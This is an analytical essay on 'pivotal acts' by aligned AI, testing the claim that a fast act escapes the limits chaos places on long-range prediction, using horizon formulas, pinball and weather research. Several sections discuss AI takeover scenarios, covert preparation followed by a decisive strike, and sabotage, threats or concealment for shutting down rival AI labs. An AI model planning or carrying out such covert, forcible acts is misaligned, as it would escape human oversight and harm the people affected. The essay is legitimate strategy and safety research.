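# Fast pivotal acts by aligned AI and the limits of prediction

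## Pivotal acts, chaos and the case for acting fast

In the literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Writers mostly imagine a small group carrying it out with an aligned AI, a system that reliably pursues what its operators, or humanity, intend. The idea developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on the safety of very capable AI.

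Planning an act of this size requires forecasts. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed forecasts eventually fail, however capable the forecaster. Some researchers conclude that even a superintelligent AI, one far beyond any human at intellectual work, would gain less from long-range strategy than people often assume. A natural answer, the fast-action reply, is that a capable system doesn't need long-range forecasts if it can finish quickly.

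### What counts as a pivotal act

The standard definition comes from Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site for AI alignment theory. It reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that its writers keep narrow because they expect people to stretch it. They expect that people whose projects turn out to matter less than they hoped will argue that the projects are still relevant through some long chain of influences.

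One of the entry's examples is an AI so tightly sealed off that it can only produce machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. It would advance mathematics, which is useful for making AI safe, but it would be one of many contributors to a large field, and the world would be in the same danger afterward. By contrast, an AI that scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would change what decides the outcome, because they could do a century of research in less than four days while everyone outside kept racing at the ordinary pace. The fifty might still fail to solve the alignment problem, so this would not save the world by itself.

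Arbital also uses a card game as a metaphor. Someone deals from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, until an ace or some special card ends the game. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the deal by 1% is far from pivotal. The act discussed here corresponds to one of the entry's candidates, a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences. In the nice case, it would do so only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage.

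"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as triumphs, which left researchers without a crisp word for winning moves alone. By late 2021 they were using it only for good events that settle a win or make it much more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post about the term, traces it to a 2015 write-up on Arbital and its popularity to a set of conversations MIRI released in 2021. The post objects to using the term for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad human-level competence or more) by a few years or decades. One commenter fairly noted that a delay can count, but only if somebody pairs it with a plan for using the time. A six-year delay is enough if that plan needs six years.

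Another participant would rather drop the term. He argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and layering their defences, hardly ever by one heroic act, and he challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. His opponent replied that AGI has no precedent, so we can learn little about it from the lack of historical examples. That reply seems to answer the objection, but it gives no positive reason to expect that a single act could work. Whichever of them is right, the narrow definition is useful for judging a particular proposal because it gives a condition the proposal must meet. After the act, other people must be unable to build the dangerous thing, either permanently or for long enough that something better can take over.

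### Why the first builder would have to hurry

The best-known argument for such an act comes from a written conversation in September 2021 between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky started from the point when AGI exists and its builders could scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. He said that in the best case, only a very few actors would have it for the next three months to two years, few enough that they could all choose to hold back. After that, too many people would have the code, and one of them would scale it up. He concluded that for humanity to survive, somebody has to do something during that period to prevent this.

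Yudkowsky said that somebody must use AGI because, if people could perform a pivotal act without it, they could do so now, and as far as he can tell no such act exists. He concluded that the builders should look for the least dangerous act, and the easiest to align an AI for, among those powerful enough to be pivotal.

Yudkowsky's usual example is self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He has said he does not propose doing this. The machines would have to work in the open world, and getting an AI to handle all the complicated details correctly would take an enormous amount of alignment work. He uses the example to convey how powerful the act must be and how far it lies outside acceptable politics. Ngo suggested a gentler alternative, using AI to make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would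 require a system able to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than having it do engineering.

The window of three months to two years is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky gave no calculation to support it. The claim that no human-doable act exists is based on one person's unsuccessful search. Much of the argument depends on that claim, because if the few actors could use the window to agree on restraint and enforce it, nobody would need to act alone. Still, the argument's structure is clear enough to work with. Rivals' progress sets a deadline that the group wanting to act has limited control over.

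### How far ahead anyone can see

Chaos sets a different kind of time limit, which would hold even without rivals. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, defines chaotic systems as those in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Its standard example is the weather. Simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather well for a few days, and these short-range forecasts keep improving, but after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical record for the same place.

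Every prediction starts with some uncertainty. Instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where people have tested them, computers round their numbers, and no system is fully isolated from its surroundings. Thermal noise and quantum effects add further uncertainty that better instruments cannot remove.

A short derivation shows what follows. Let δ be the error at the start and λ the rate at which it grows, so that after a time t the error is δe^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error the plan can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches that size:

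δe^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

**T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)**

The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Heninger and Johnson do not write the formula out, but it follows directly from exponential growth, and they state its main consequence, which is that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns. Measure ten times better and the horizon moves out by 2.3 Lyapunov times. Measure ten times better again, presumably at much greater expense, and it moves out by another 2.3. Doubling the horizon means squaring the ratio Δ/δ, so a planner who could tolerate an error a thousand times the starting one would need measurements good enough to make that a million. (The formula treats λ as constant and holds only while the error is small compared with the whole system. In practice λ is an average.)

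Better instruments shrink δ and a more forgiving plan enlarges Δ, but both are inside the logarithm, so improving them extends the prediction horizon only logarithmically. The growth rate λ is outside the logarithm, so a planner who finds a route through a system with half the growth rate can predict twice as far ahead with the same measurements.

In an article for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger did the calculations for a simplified game of pinball. The board has only three circular disks, each 2 cm in radius, with 5 cm gaps between them. It is flat and frictionless, the ball bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

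Two balls launched on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike the first disk at slightly different points on its curve, so they leave in slightly different directions. If the points of impact differ by an angle dθ, the outgoing paths differ by 2dθ, and the balls are at least 2L·dθ apart after crossing the gap L to the next disk. For a disk of radius R, trigonometry then shows that the distance between the balls grows by a factor of at least 2L/R per bounce. Heninger's measurements give a minimum factor of 10/2, or 5.

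If a player could place the ball to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, fivefold growth at each bounce would multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or roughly 244 million, after 12 bounces. The uncertainty would then be 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit a disk dead centre, another that started an atom's width away would miss it completely. Better engineering can't solve this, because at this scale Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that fixing the position more tightly makes the velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, no matter how intelligent they are or how good their simulation is.

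In the horizon formula, λ here is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so measuring ten times better adds ln 10/ln 5 bounces, or about 1.4. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives a horizon of a little over three bounces. Making it a million times more accurate, which reaches the atomic limit, extends the horizon to just under twelve. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with superb cameras and machining could beat a human at predicting the eighth bounce, but its predictions would still fail by about the twelfth.

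Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger's explanation is that professionals mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it carefully up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and repeat. Keeping the ball where λ is low helps them more than sharper eyesight would.

### What chaos leaves to intelligence

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use this kind of reasoning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) to argue against the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems with goals of their own outmanoeuvre humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering, but doubt that it would have a decisive advantage in long-term strategy.

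Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal yields a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a won chess game or a program that meets a specification. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. As the horizon lengthens, forecasting errors rise until they level off at what a simple rule of thumb would achieve. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple one until that point, after which they do equally well. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises skipping questions that are easily predictable or hopelessly unpredictable and working on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

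They argue that an AI with long-term goals would therefore compete against humans who have short-term AI systems of their own, not against unaided humans as people have imagined. Those humans would share most of the advantage that intelligence brings. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one run entirely by AI, and expect the all-AI firm to have at most a small advantage. An AI might well far outperform a human as an engineer, but it would have much less room to do so as a chief executive.

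Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that they do not claim firms and countries meet the formal definition of a chaotic system, only that sensitivity to starting conditions is crucial. The horizon formula is therefore only a qualitative guide to politics and markets, and any value of λ for a government would be a guess.

They cite Swedish data on men's scores in the army's entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. Medical doctors scored highest, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and economists about 1.0. Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet those chief executives earned 1.9 million kronor a year, compared with 640,000 for the doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about three standard deviations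 above the mean, but the average scores of these leaders are far lower.

The inference is shaky. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos lowers the marginal benefit of more intelligence but need not reduce the skill that optimal performance requires, because finding good rules of thumb and learning to use them is also hard. The Swedish pattern also has another possible explanation. If firms want executives who are both clever and charismatic, and few people are outstanding at both, the average executive will be less clever than the average doctor even if every extra bit of cleverness makes an executive better at the job.

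The figures also give evidence for both sides. Among chief executives, the average score rises with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations in firms of 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in the middle group and 0.85 in the largest. Bigger firms involve more people and presumably longer plans, which are the criteria Barak and Edelman use to identify long-term jobs, so in this comparison longer horizons go with higher scores. Executives of the largest firms also score only slightly below lawyers and judges, at 0.9, whose jobs Barak and Edelman count as short-horizon.

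A reader on Barak and Edelman's blog raised a different objection to the classification. He wrote that science is full of long programmes, and gave the example of Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which nobody could be sure was useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. A second reader observed that an AI needs only one long plan that works, so an argument about typical plans cannot settle the matter.

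AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence's advantage in chaotic domains is probably smaller than one might expect, but denies that anyone has shown it to be close to zero. Many things humans do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

### The fast-action reply

None of this counts against the short-term advantage, which Barak and Edelman explicitly affirm. The reply is therefore that a system much better than its opponents at short tasks, but no better at long ones, should choose a short plan.

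Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full as a defence of pivotal acts, so the version below is a reconstruction. The closest precedent is a brief comment in the forum discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. The commenter, who had a hostile AI in mind, wrote that if a superintelligence has no advantage in complex long-term plans, it will instead make simple short-term ones in areas where it is far ahead, such as engineering. For an aligned AI, the commenter only suggested, half-jokingly, that it should invent immortality and buy the world with the proceeds instead of poring over performance indicators.

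According to the study guide SuperSummary, the takeover scenario in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has four phases: researchers create a seed AI, the AI improves itself, it prepares covertly, and it strikes openly. Long preparation followed by a quick, decisive strike fits the fast-action reply, but Bostrom's reason for this sequence is concealment, which does not depend on forecasts becoming outdated. Barak and Edelman cite his scenarios as examples of long-term planning, which might involve setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without detection, so they may consider a plan long-term even if it ends in a one-day strike.

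Put as an argument, the reply runs:

1. Every forecast on which an act depends stays within tolerance for some time T, and no amount of intelligence extends T by much.
2. A sufficiently capable aligned system can complete the act in less time than the shortest of these horizons.
3. So chaos does not prevent the act.

The first premise is the chaos argument itself. Anyone who makes the reply accepts that the limit exists and claims only that the act fits inside it, so the whole dispute is over the second premise and what "complete" means there.

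The concession rules out the kind of scheme that AI Impacts calls ridiculous. In that scheme, an AI says something to its keeper that changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person they meet, and so on through a chain of events that no human could follow, until the AI has its factories. A defender of the fast-action reply has to give up every plan like that, including benevolent ones.

An act fast enough to beat rivals may still take too long to predict reliably. A two-month act would fit within even the shortest version of Yudkowsky's window, but if any step depended on the weather on a particular day, the planner would be relying on a forecast six times longer than the ten days the atmosphere allows. The prediction horizon depends on what the act affects, and in some cases it is presumably much longer than ten days.

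Compression, meaning a shorter time between the first open step and completion, has a limit of its own that the pinball table makes visible. The ball's horizon is twelve bounces, and it stays at twelve bounces whether they take a minute or a second. Where errors multiply with every interaction, hurrying through the same interactions gains nothing, and the planner needs fewer of them. Where errors grow with the clock, as in the weather, hurrying does help. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers are an extreme case of work that compresses well, since a century of thought inside a computer barely touches the outside world. Deploying what they invent would be another matter. (A planner who can observe and correct along the way may also last beyond T, much as the pinball player does by catching the ball, though corrections take time.)

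Arbital defines a pivotal act by its effects a billion years later, but the reply covers only the period up to T. The reply fits that definition only if the finished act leaves the world in a state that no longer depends on the details, as when a joker permanently keeps the aces in the deck, rather than one that someone has to maintain. The time spent preparing the act raises a similar problem before the act begins.

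Barak and Edelman do not discuss pivotal acts, but they favour pairing people who have long-term aims with AI systems that excel at short tasks. That arrangement describes the operators of an aligned AI fairly well, and a rival laboratory or a government just as well. Anyone who relies on the fast-action reply therefore has to establish whether speed helps an aligned system carry out everything a pivotal act must include, and whether it helps those who would resist or pre-empt the act just as much.

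## State the act and separate its phases

Nobody can check a claim that a pivotal act would take two days without knowing what must be true at the end and how long it must stay true. An act meant to "stop dangerous AI" might be complete when no rival has a working system, or only when no rival can build one for the next ten years. A two-day operation could achieve the first and still leave rivals able to build new systems within a year.

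Yudkowsky gives the act a rough deadline. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. He rejects milder proposals because they would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thinks that even if every powerful developer held back, the deadline would only be postponed, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. These figures are guesses, like his earlier window of three months to two years, but they make the aim specific enough for a critic to test, because they specify whom the act has to stop and from roughly what date.

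The end point can also be an event. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that its development will be safe and controllable. The conditions for ending the prohibition are clear, but nobody knows whether meeting them would take five years or fifty, so anyone planning to enforce it would have to be ready for either.

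### Preparation, execution and holding

It helps to divide any act into three phases. Preparation lasts until the act becomes visible to the people who would oppose it. Execution runs from the first open step until the decisive change is complete. Holding is the period over which the change has to last. In the fast-action reply, compression applies only to execution.

Preparation usually includes both work that faster thinking speeds up, such as design, and waiting that it doesn't shorten, such as waiting for construction. Execution may be possible to shorten too, but often only by moving work into preparation. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h needs about 22 hours to reach the opposite side of the Earth, so an act that had to move objects all over the world would take most of a day unless they were already in place. Putting them in place beforehand shortens the open phase, but it lengthens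 the hidden phase and adds to what must be concealed.

Working faster can't shorten the holding phase, because the proposer promised a halt of a set length. A ten-year halt takes ten years unless its purpose is met early, for instance because researchers solve the alignment problem ahead of schedule. A fast AI might well help with that research, but its value would then come from the research rather than from how quickly it could strike.

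### Sorting the published candidates

The published candidates differ greatly in which phases take the most time. One critic, arguing in 2022 that AI developers should not plan such acts, listed four ways a developer might forcibly shut down other projects: cyber sabotage, physical sabotage, social sabotage and threats. The table adds these to Yudkowsky's example and Arbital's candidates. None of the candidates comes with a schedule, so the last column is mostly inferred from each one's aim.

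| Candidate | What must be true at the end | Kind of act | Where most of the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying all GPUs | Nobody has the chips to train a dangerous AI | Strike, then a standing regime | Preparation, then preventing replacement |
| Cyber sabotage | Rivals have lost data they need | Strike | Holding, while rivals try to rebuild |
| Physical sabotage | Rivals have lost hardware they need | Strike | Holding, while rivals try to rebuild |
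| Social sabotage | Rivals have closed by legal means | Programme | Execution, in public, probably for months or years |
| Threats | Rivals have agreed to stop | Standing regime | Holding, for as long as the threat must stay credible |
| Uploaded researchers | Researchers have had a century or so to work on alignment | Programme | Preparation; the century itself takes under four days |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Some people are far more capable than anyone alive now | Long programme | Preparation, probably for 15 years or more |
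| Worldwide monitoring | Nobody can build a dangerous AI unnoticed | Standing regime | Holding, with no end date |

In forum discussions of the GPU example, some people pointed out that destroying the existing chips would not be pivotal, since manufacturers would make more. A fuller version also prevents anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU until somebody lifts the restriction. That version satisfies the narrow definition, but only because the restriction continues indefinitely, so the example is not the pure strike it appears to be.

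Uploading researchers so that they can do a century's worth of thinking does not by itself stop any rival from building dangerous AI. If stopping rivals is the aim, the upload is preparation for a later act, however quickly it is done.

It may not go quickly either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the general point that adding artificial researchers speeds up only the thinking, since they must still run experiments and collect data. For people running at 10,000 times normal speed, a one-day test in the outside world means a wait of about 27 years. This doesn't matter if pure thought can solve alignment, but if alignment requires training AI systems and watching what they do, the uploads would spend most of their century waiting.

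Human intelligence enhancement is far slower. Arbital requires the best enhanced people to be qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. An *FAQ* about reprogenetics, the genetic enhancement of future children, concedes that the approach is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, because the children would be too young to contribute much. Some people hope to enhance adults in about five years, while a sceptic on the forums expects large gains to take at least 15 to 20. Even five years is longer than the two years Yudkowsky allows. It therefore makes more sense to pursue enhancement during a halt than to rely on it to bring one about, and the halt would have to last at least as long as the enhancement takes.

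Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies only as a borderline case. Such a regime would be founded on a particular date, presumably after long negotiations. Nearly everything it achieved would come afterward, from inspections repeated year after year, and working faster would not let the inspectors finish early.

### What sets the minimum time

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that fast thinking does not make everything fast. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people would still respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. He concludes that a major project may have a minimum duration that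 more intelligence cannot reduce.

Amodei expects that intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around many of these limits, for example through new laboratory methods that replace tests on live animals. But such workarounds take time to develop, so a group with a six-month deadline would benefit less from them than medicine would over a decade.

Experiments are probably the hardest part of preparation to shorten. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that running many tests in parallel raises throughput, but knowledge still accumulates in sequence. If a design needs ten three-week rounds of testing, and each depends on the one before, the work takes thirty weeks however many benches the laboratory has. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of rounds, perhaps to four, but each round would still take three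 weeks.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that improve their successors. According to the paper, the time per round of improvement seems very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. The relevant rounds take from months to decades, with developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology at the slow end. How much such delays would matter overall is unknown, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence is lacking.

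There is more evidence on manufacturing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. In the most comparable cases they studied of wars suddenly raising demand, annual production growth multiplied by about 1.4 to 2.2, and the American synthetic rubber industry needed four years to grow from almost nothing during the Second World War. Drones are an exception, since production for the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and passed two million a year.

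Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is much more optimistic about growth. He uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Yet even he expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

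Neither estimate is a true minimum, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories, and Binder assumes no new technology. A pivotal act usually presupposes an AI that could improve on both. Still, given these estimates, someone whose plan requires a new industry within weeks has to explain which of these delays the AI would remove, and how.

Chip-making has some of the most stubborn delays. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, puts the time to build a cutting-edge plant at two to four years. A single batch of silicon can take months to pass through thousands of process steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, so engineers must run real batches to find out. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office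 work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in chip output from 7% to about 8.4–9.1% over the next two or three years, even with capable humanoid robots. He is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess, and the AI he has in mind is weaker than the one most pivotal acts require. (These delays also work in favour of some acts. If rivals lose a plant that takes three years to replace, the replacement time contributes to the holding phase.)

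*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that physical limits will hold back progress less than all this suggests. In its simple model, a thousandfold increase in AI research effort would produce more than a century of technological progress in a decade. The paper raises the required increase to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The gains would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics. Because the forecast is about research in general, a particular project could still face long delays. Preparation time might fall a great deal for a plan that needs mainly computation, but hardly at all for one that requires new factories.

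The time people need to make decisions also sets a minimum on how long the act takes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would not think, negotiate or learn any faster, and many institutions would keep rigid schedules. An act that needs approval from a company's board, a government or a treaty partner must wait for it. Its operators could save time by removing the approvals, but this would change who had agreed to the act, and the proposer should treat that as a change to the proposal.

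Amodei adds that an aligned AI would not want to break laws, harm people or disrupt society, so it would respect some delays that a hostile AI could ignore. Whether this applies to a pivotal act depends on whose intentions the AI follows. An AI aligned with a small group of operators might carry out sabotage if they asked for it, but one aligned in Amodei's sense would refuse. That would rule out most of the strikes in the table, regardless of how long they took.

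### An example with dates

Suppose, for illustration, that a group prepares for 18 months, from 1 January 2030 to 30 June 2031. It carries out the act on 1 and 2 July 2031, and the effect must last ten years, until 2 July 2041. Preparation takes 546 days, execution takes 2 days, and holding the effect takes 3,653 days, for a total of 4,201 days. Execution is about 0.05% of the total.

If the AI could act instantly, the time from the start of preparation to the end of the act would fall from 548 days to 546, or by less than 0.4%, and the ten years would remain. To beat a rival who would finish in early 2031, the group would have to shorten preparation.

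How much AI could shorten preparation depends on how the 18 months divide. Suppose six months are design work and twelve are construction and testing that the AI cannot speed up. If it does the design work a hundred times faster, the six months become about two days and preparation takes a little over a year. If it does the design work a million times faster, preparation still takes a year. Even if AI made every part of preparation ten times faster, the 546 days would become about 55, still 27 times as long as the act itself.

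### Why the two days may still matter most

A defender of the fast-action reply can fairly object that calendar time is the wrong measure. If the preparations are secret and opponents cannot undo the finished act, they can interfere only during the two open days. Cutting those days to an hour could decide the outcome even though it hardly shortens the total time. Yudkowsky makes the related point in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at an act as large as destroying all GPUs, because people will notice. A group with only one chance has good reason to make the exposed part as short as possible.

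How much speed helps depends on how quickly opponents can respond. If they need a day, a one-hour act has a decisive advantage over a two-day act because only the one-hour act finishes before they can respond. If they need three weeks, a two-day act is already fast enough and the extra speed gains nothing.

Some invented probabilities show how far the objection goes. Suppose opponents have a 20% chance of wrecking the act on each of the two open days. They have only a 0.05% chance per day of discovering and stopping the preparations, and a 0.01% chance per day of undoing the result during the ten years. The chance of getting through each phase is then:

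- preparation: 0.9995⁵⁴⁶ ≈ 0.76
- execution: 0.8² = 0.64
- holding: 0.9999³⁶⁵³ ≈ 0.69

Multiplying these gives the plan about a 34% chance of success. Instantaneous execution would raise it to about 53%. So a phase that takes up 0.05% of the schedule can be the most dangerous of the three, and the defender is right that its share of the time badly understates its importance. But even with instantaneous execution, the plan would fail almost half the time, because small daily risks add up over hundreds or thousands of days.

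The objection is strongest if those two risks are close to zero, and there are reasons to doubt that either is. Large preparations are hard to hide. Denain and Rivière estimate that building enough factories for ten million humanoid robots a year would take around 40,000 construction workers. A plan that needed only computation would be easier to conceal, though it would still need people and a data centre. On the holding phase, one participant in the forum discussion of the GPU example expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as the act took place. Another replied that a team with such a capability could probably deter an attack, but admitted that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into that position.

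A leak would also move the boundary between the phases. If a rival learns of the plan six months into preparation, the act becomes visible at that point, and the group has to continue preparing for another twelve months with its plan exposed before it reaches the two days it was relying on.

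## Estimate how far ahead each step can be predicted

The steps of a two-day act depend on different things, such as machinery, the weather, the people on duty that night and the governments that hear about it the next morning, and each of these becomes unpredictable after a different length of time. The fast-action reply holds only if the act finishes within the shortest of these horizons, so someone has to estimate a horizon for every step.

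The forecast period for a step starts when the planner last commits to something that depends on the forecast, which can be long before the act begins. The group in the earlier example prepares for 18 months and acts on 1 July 2031. If it chooses a site on 1 July 2030 because it expects the local government not to interfere, and cannot move afterward, it is relying on a one-year political forecast for a two-day act.

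### Which variable the step needs

Suppose one step of a plan is to photograph a place from orbit at nine on a certain morning, and another is for a ship to cross an ocean within six weeks. Both depend on the weather. Planning the photograph requires a forecast of the cloud over one spot at one hour, which nobody can make a month ahead. Old shipping records are good enough to predict the crossing, as long as storms are roughly normal for the season.

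Heninger and Johnson point out that in relatively simple chaotic systems, a forecaster can often predict the statistics of the motion even when they can't predict its exact course. They give two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, and in multistable chaos, the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it started. A step that relies on averages is therefore safe only while those averages stay the same, and an act meant to change the world decisively seems likely to change them.

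Prediction horizons can differ greatly within one physical system. *Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (2023) uses a heavily simplified climate model in which the tropical part has a Lyapunov time of about seven years, consistent with the slow dynamics of El Niño. Errors in day-to-day weather outside the tropics grow by the same factor within days.

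Ignoring detail can even improve a forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale processes. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of networks given everything. The growth rate λ was also about an eighth as large. Pangu-Weather, a published AI weather model, showed the same pattern. The version with one-day time steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps.

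Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain this by saying that the coarser networks learn how small-scale processes affect the large scale on average, without the rapid error growth that comes from simulating them. Slower error growth helps a planner more than a more accurate instrument would, because λ is outside the logarithm in the horizon formula. But AI weather models also do badly on "grey swans", extremes with no precedent in their training data. A pivotal act would have no precedent either, so a forecaster who has learned how governments behave on average may be least reliable when the planner needs the forecast.

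### Weather, the best-measured case

Since the 1960s, meteorologists have estimated that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz offered an explanation in 1969, arguing that errors in the smallest features spread to larger and larger ones.

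Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe how a tiny error is thought to grow in a weather forecast. The error first changes which clouds form where convection is strong, and within 6 to 12 hours the predicted clouds there bear no relation to the real ones. Waves and outflowing air then carry the disturbance away from the storms. It keeps growing until, after about two weeks, even planet-wide weather patterns differ from the forecast.

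In the atmosphere, the limit is stricter than the horizon formula suggests because λ is not constant. Smaller errors occur in smaller features, which change faster, so the errors grow faster and each tenfold improvement in measurement adds less prediction time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all possible improvements together would add less than eight days.

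Selz and Craig tested this with ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the equations of physics. They reduced the uncertainty in the starting state step by step, from today's level to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the uncertainty was about a tenth of today's. Further reductions helped less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much error is acceptable, which they set at a quarter of the maximum spread, but the horizon levelled off at each resolution they tried.

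Other estimates are close to this. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) used two high-resolution global models. According to Penn State, where Fuqing Zhang worked, reliable daily forecasts then reached nine or ten days, and new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades if the initial error were cut tenfold. (In the horizon formula, gaining five days from a tenfold improvement gives a Lyapunov time of about 2.2 days, so errors double every day and a half.) *Confronting the unpredictable* (Hosansky, 2019) describes the work of Falko Judt of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who puts the limit at two to three weeks even with an ideal model and nearly perfect observations.

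Vonich and Hakim (2025) pose the most serious challenge to these figures in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather six hours at a time. They made a forecast for a past date, compared it with the actual weather, and used calculus to trace the error back through the network and find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced it. They made those changes and repeated the process many times.

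They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. They ran 61 of these at higher numerical precision, and those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. The changes to the starting state were a plausible size, about as large as the ordinary errors in analyses of the atmosphere.

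But Vonich and Hakim had to know the outcome to find these starting states. They present the result as proof that such states exist, and leave open whether anyone could identify one in real time. The changes may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

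Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the second worry much more pressing. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each past stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both gave 80%. So you can't tell from a large improvement in fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

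They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the changes cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Much of the original gain was therefore probably specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

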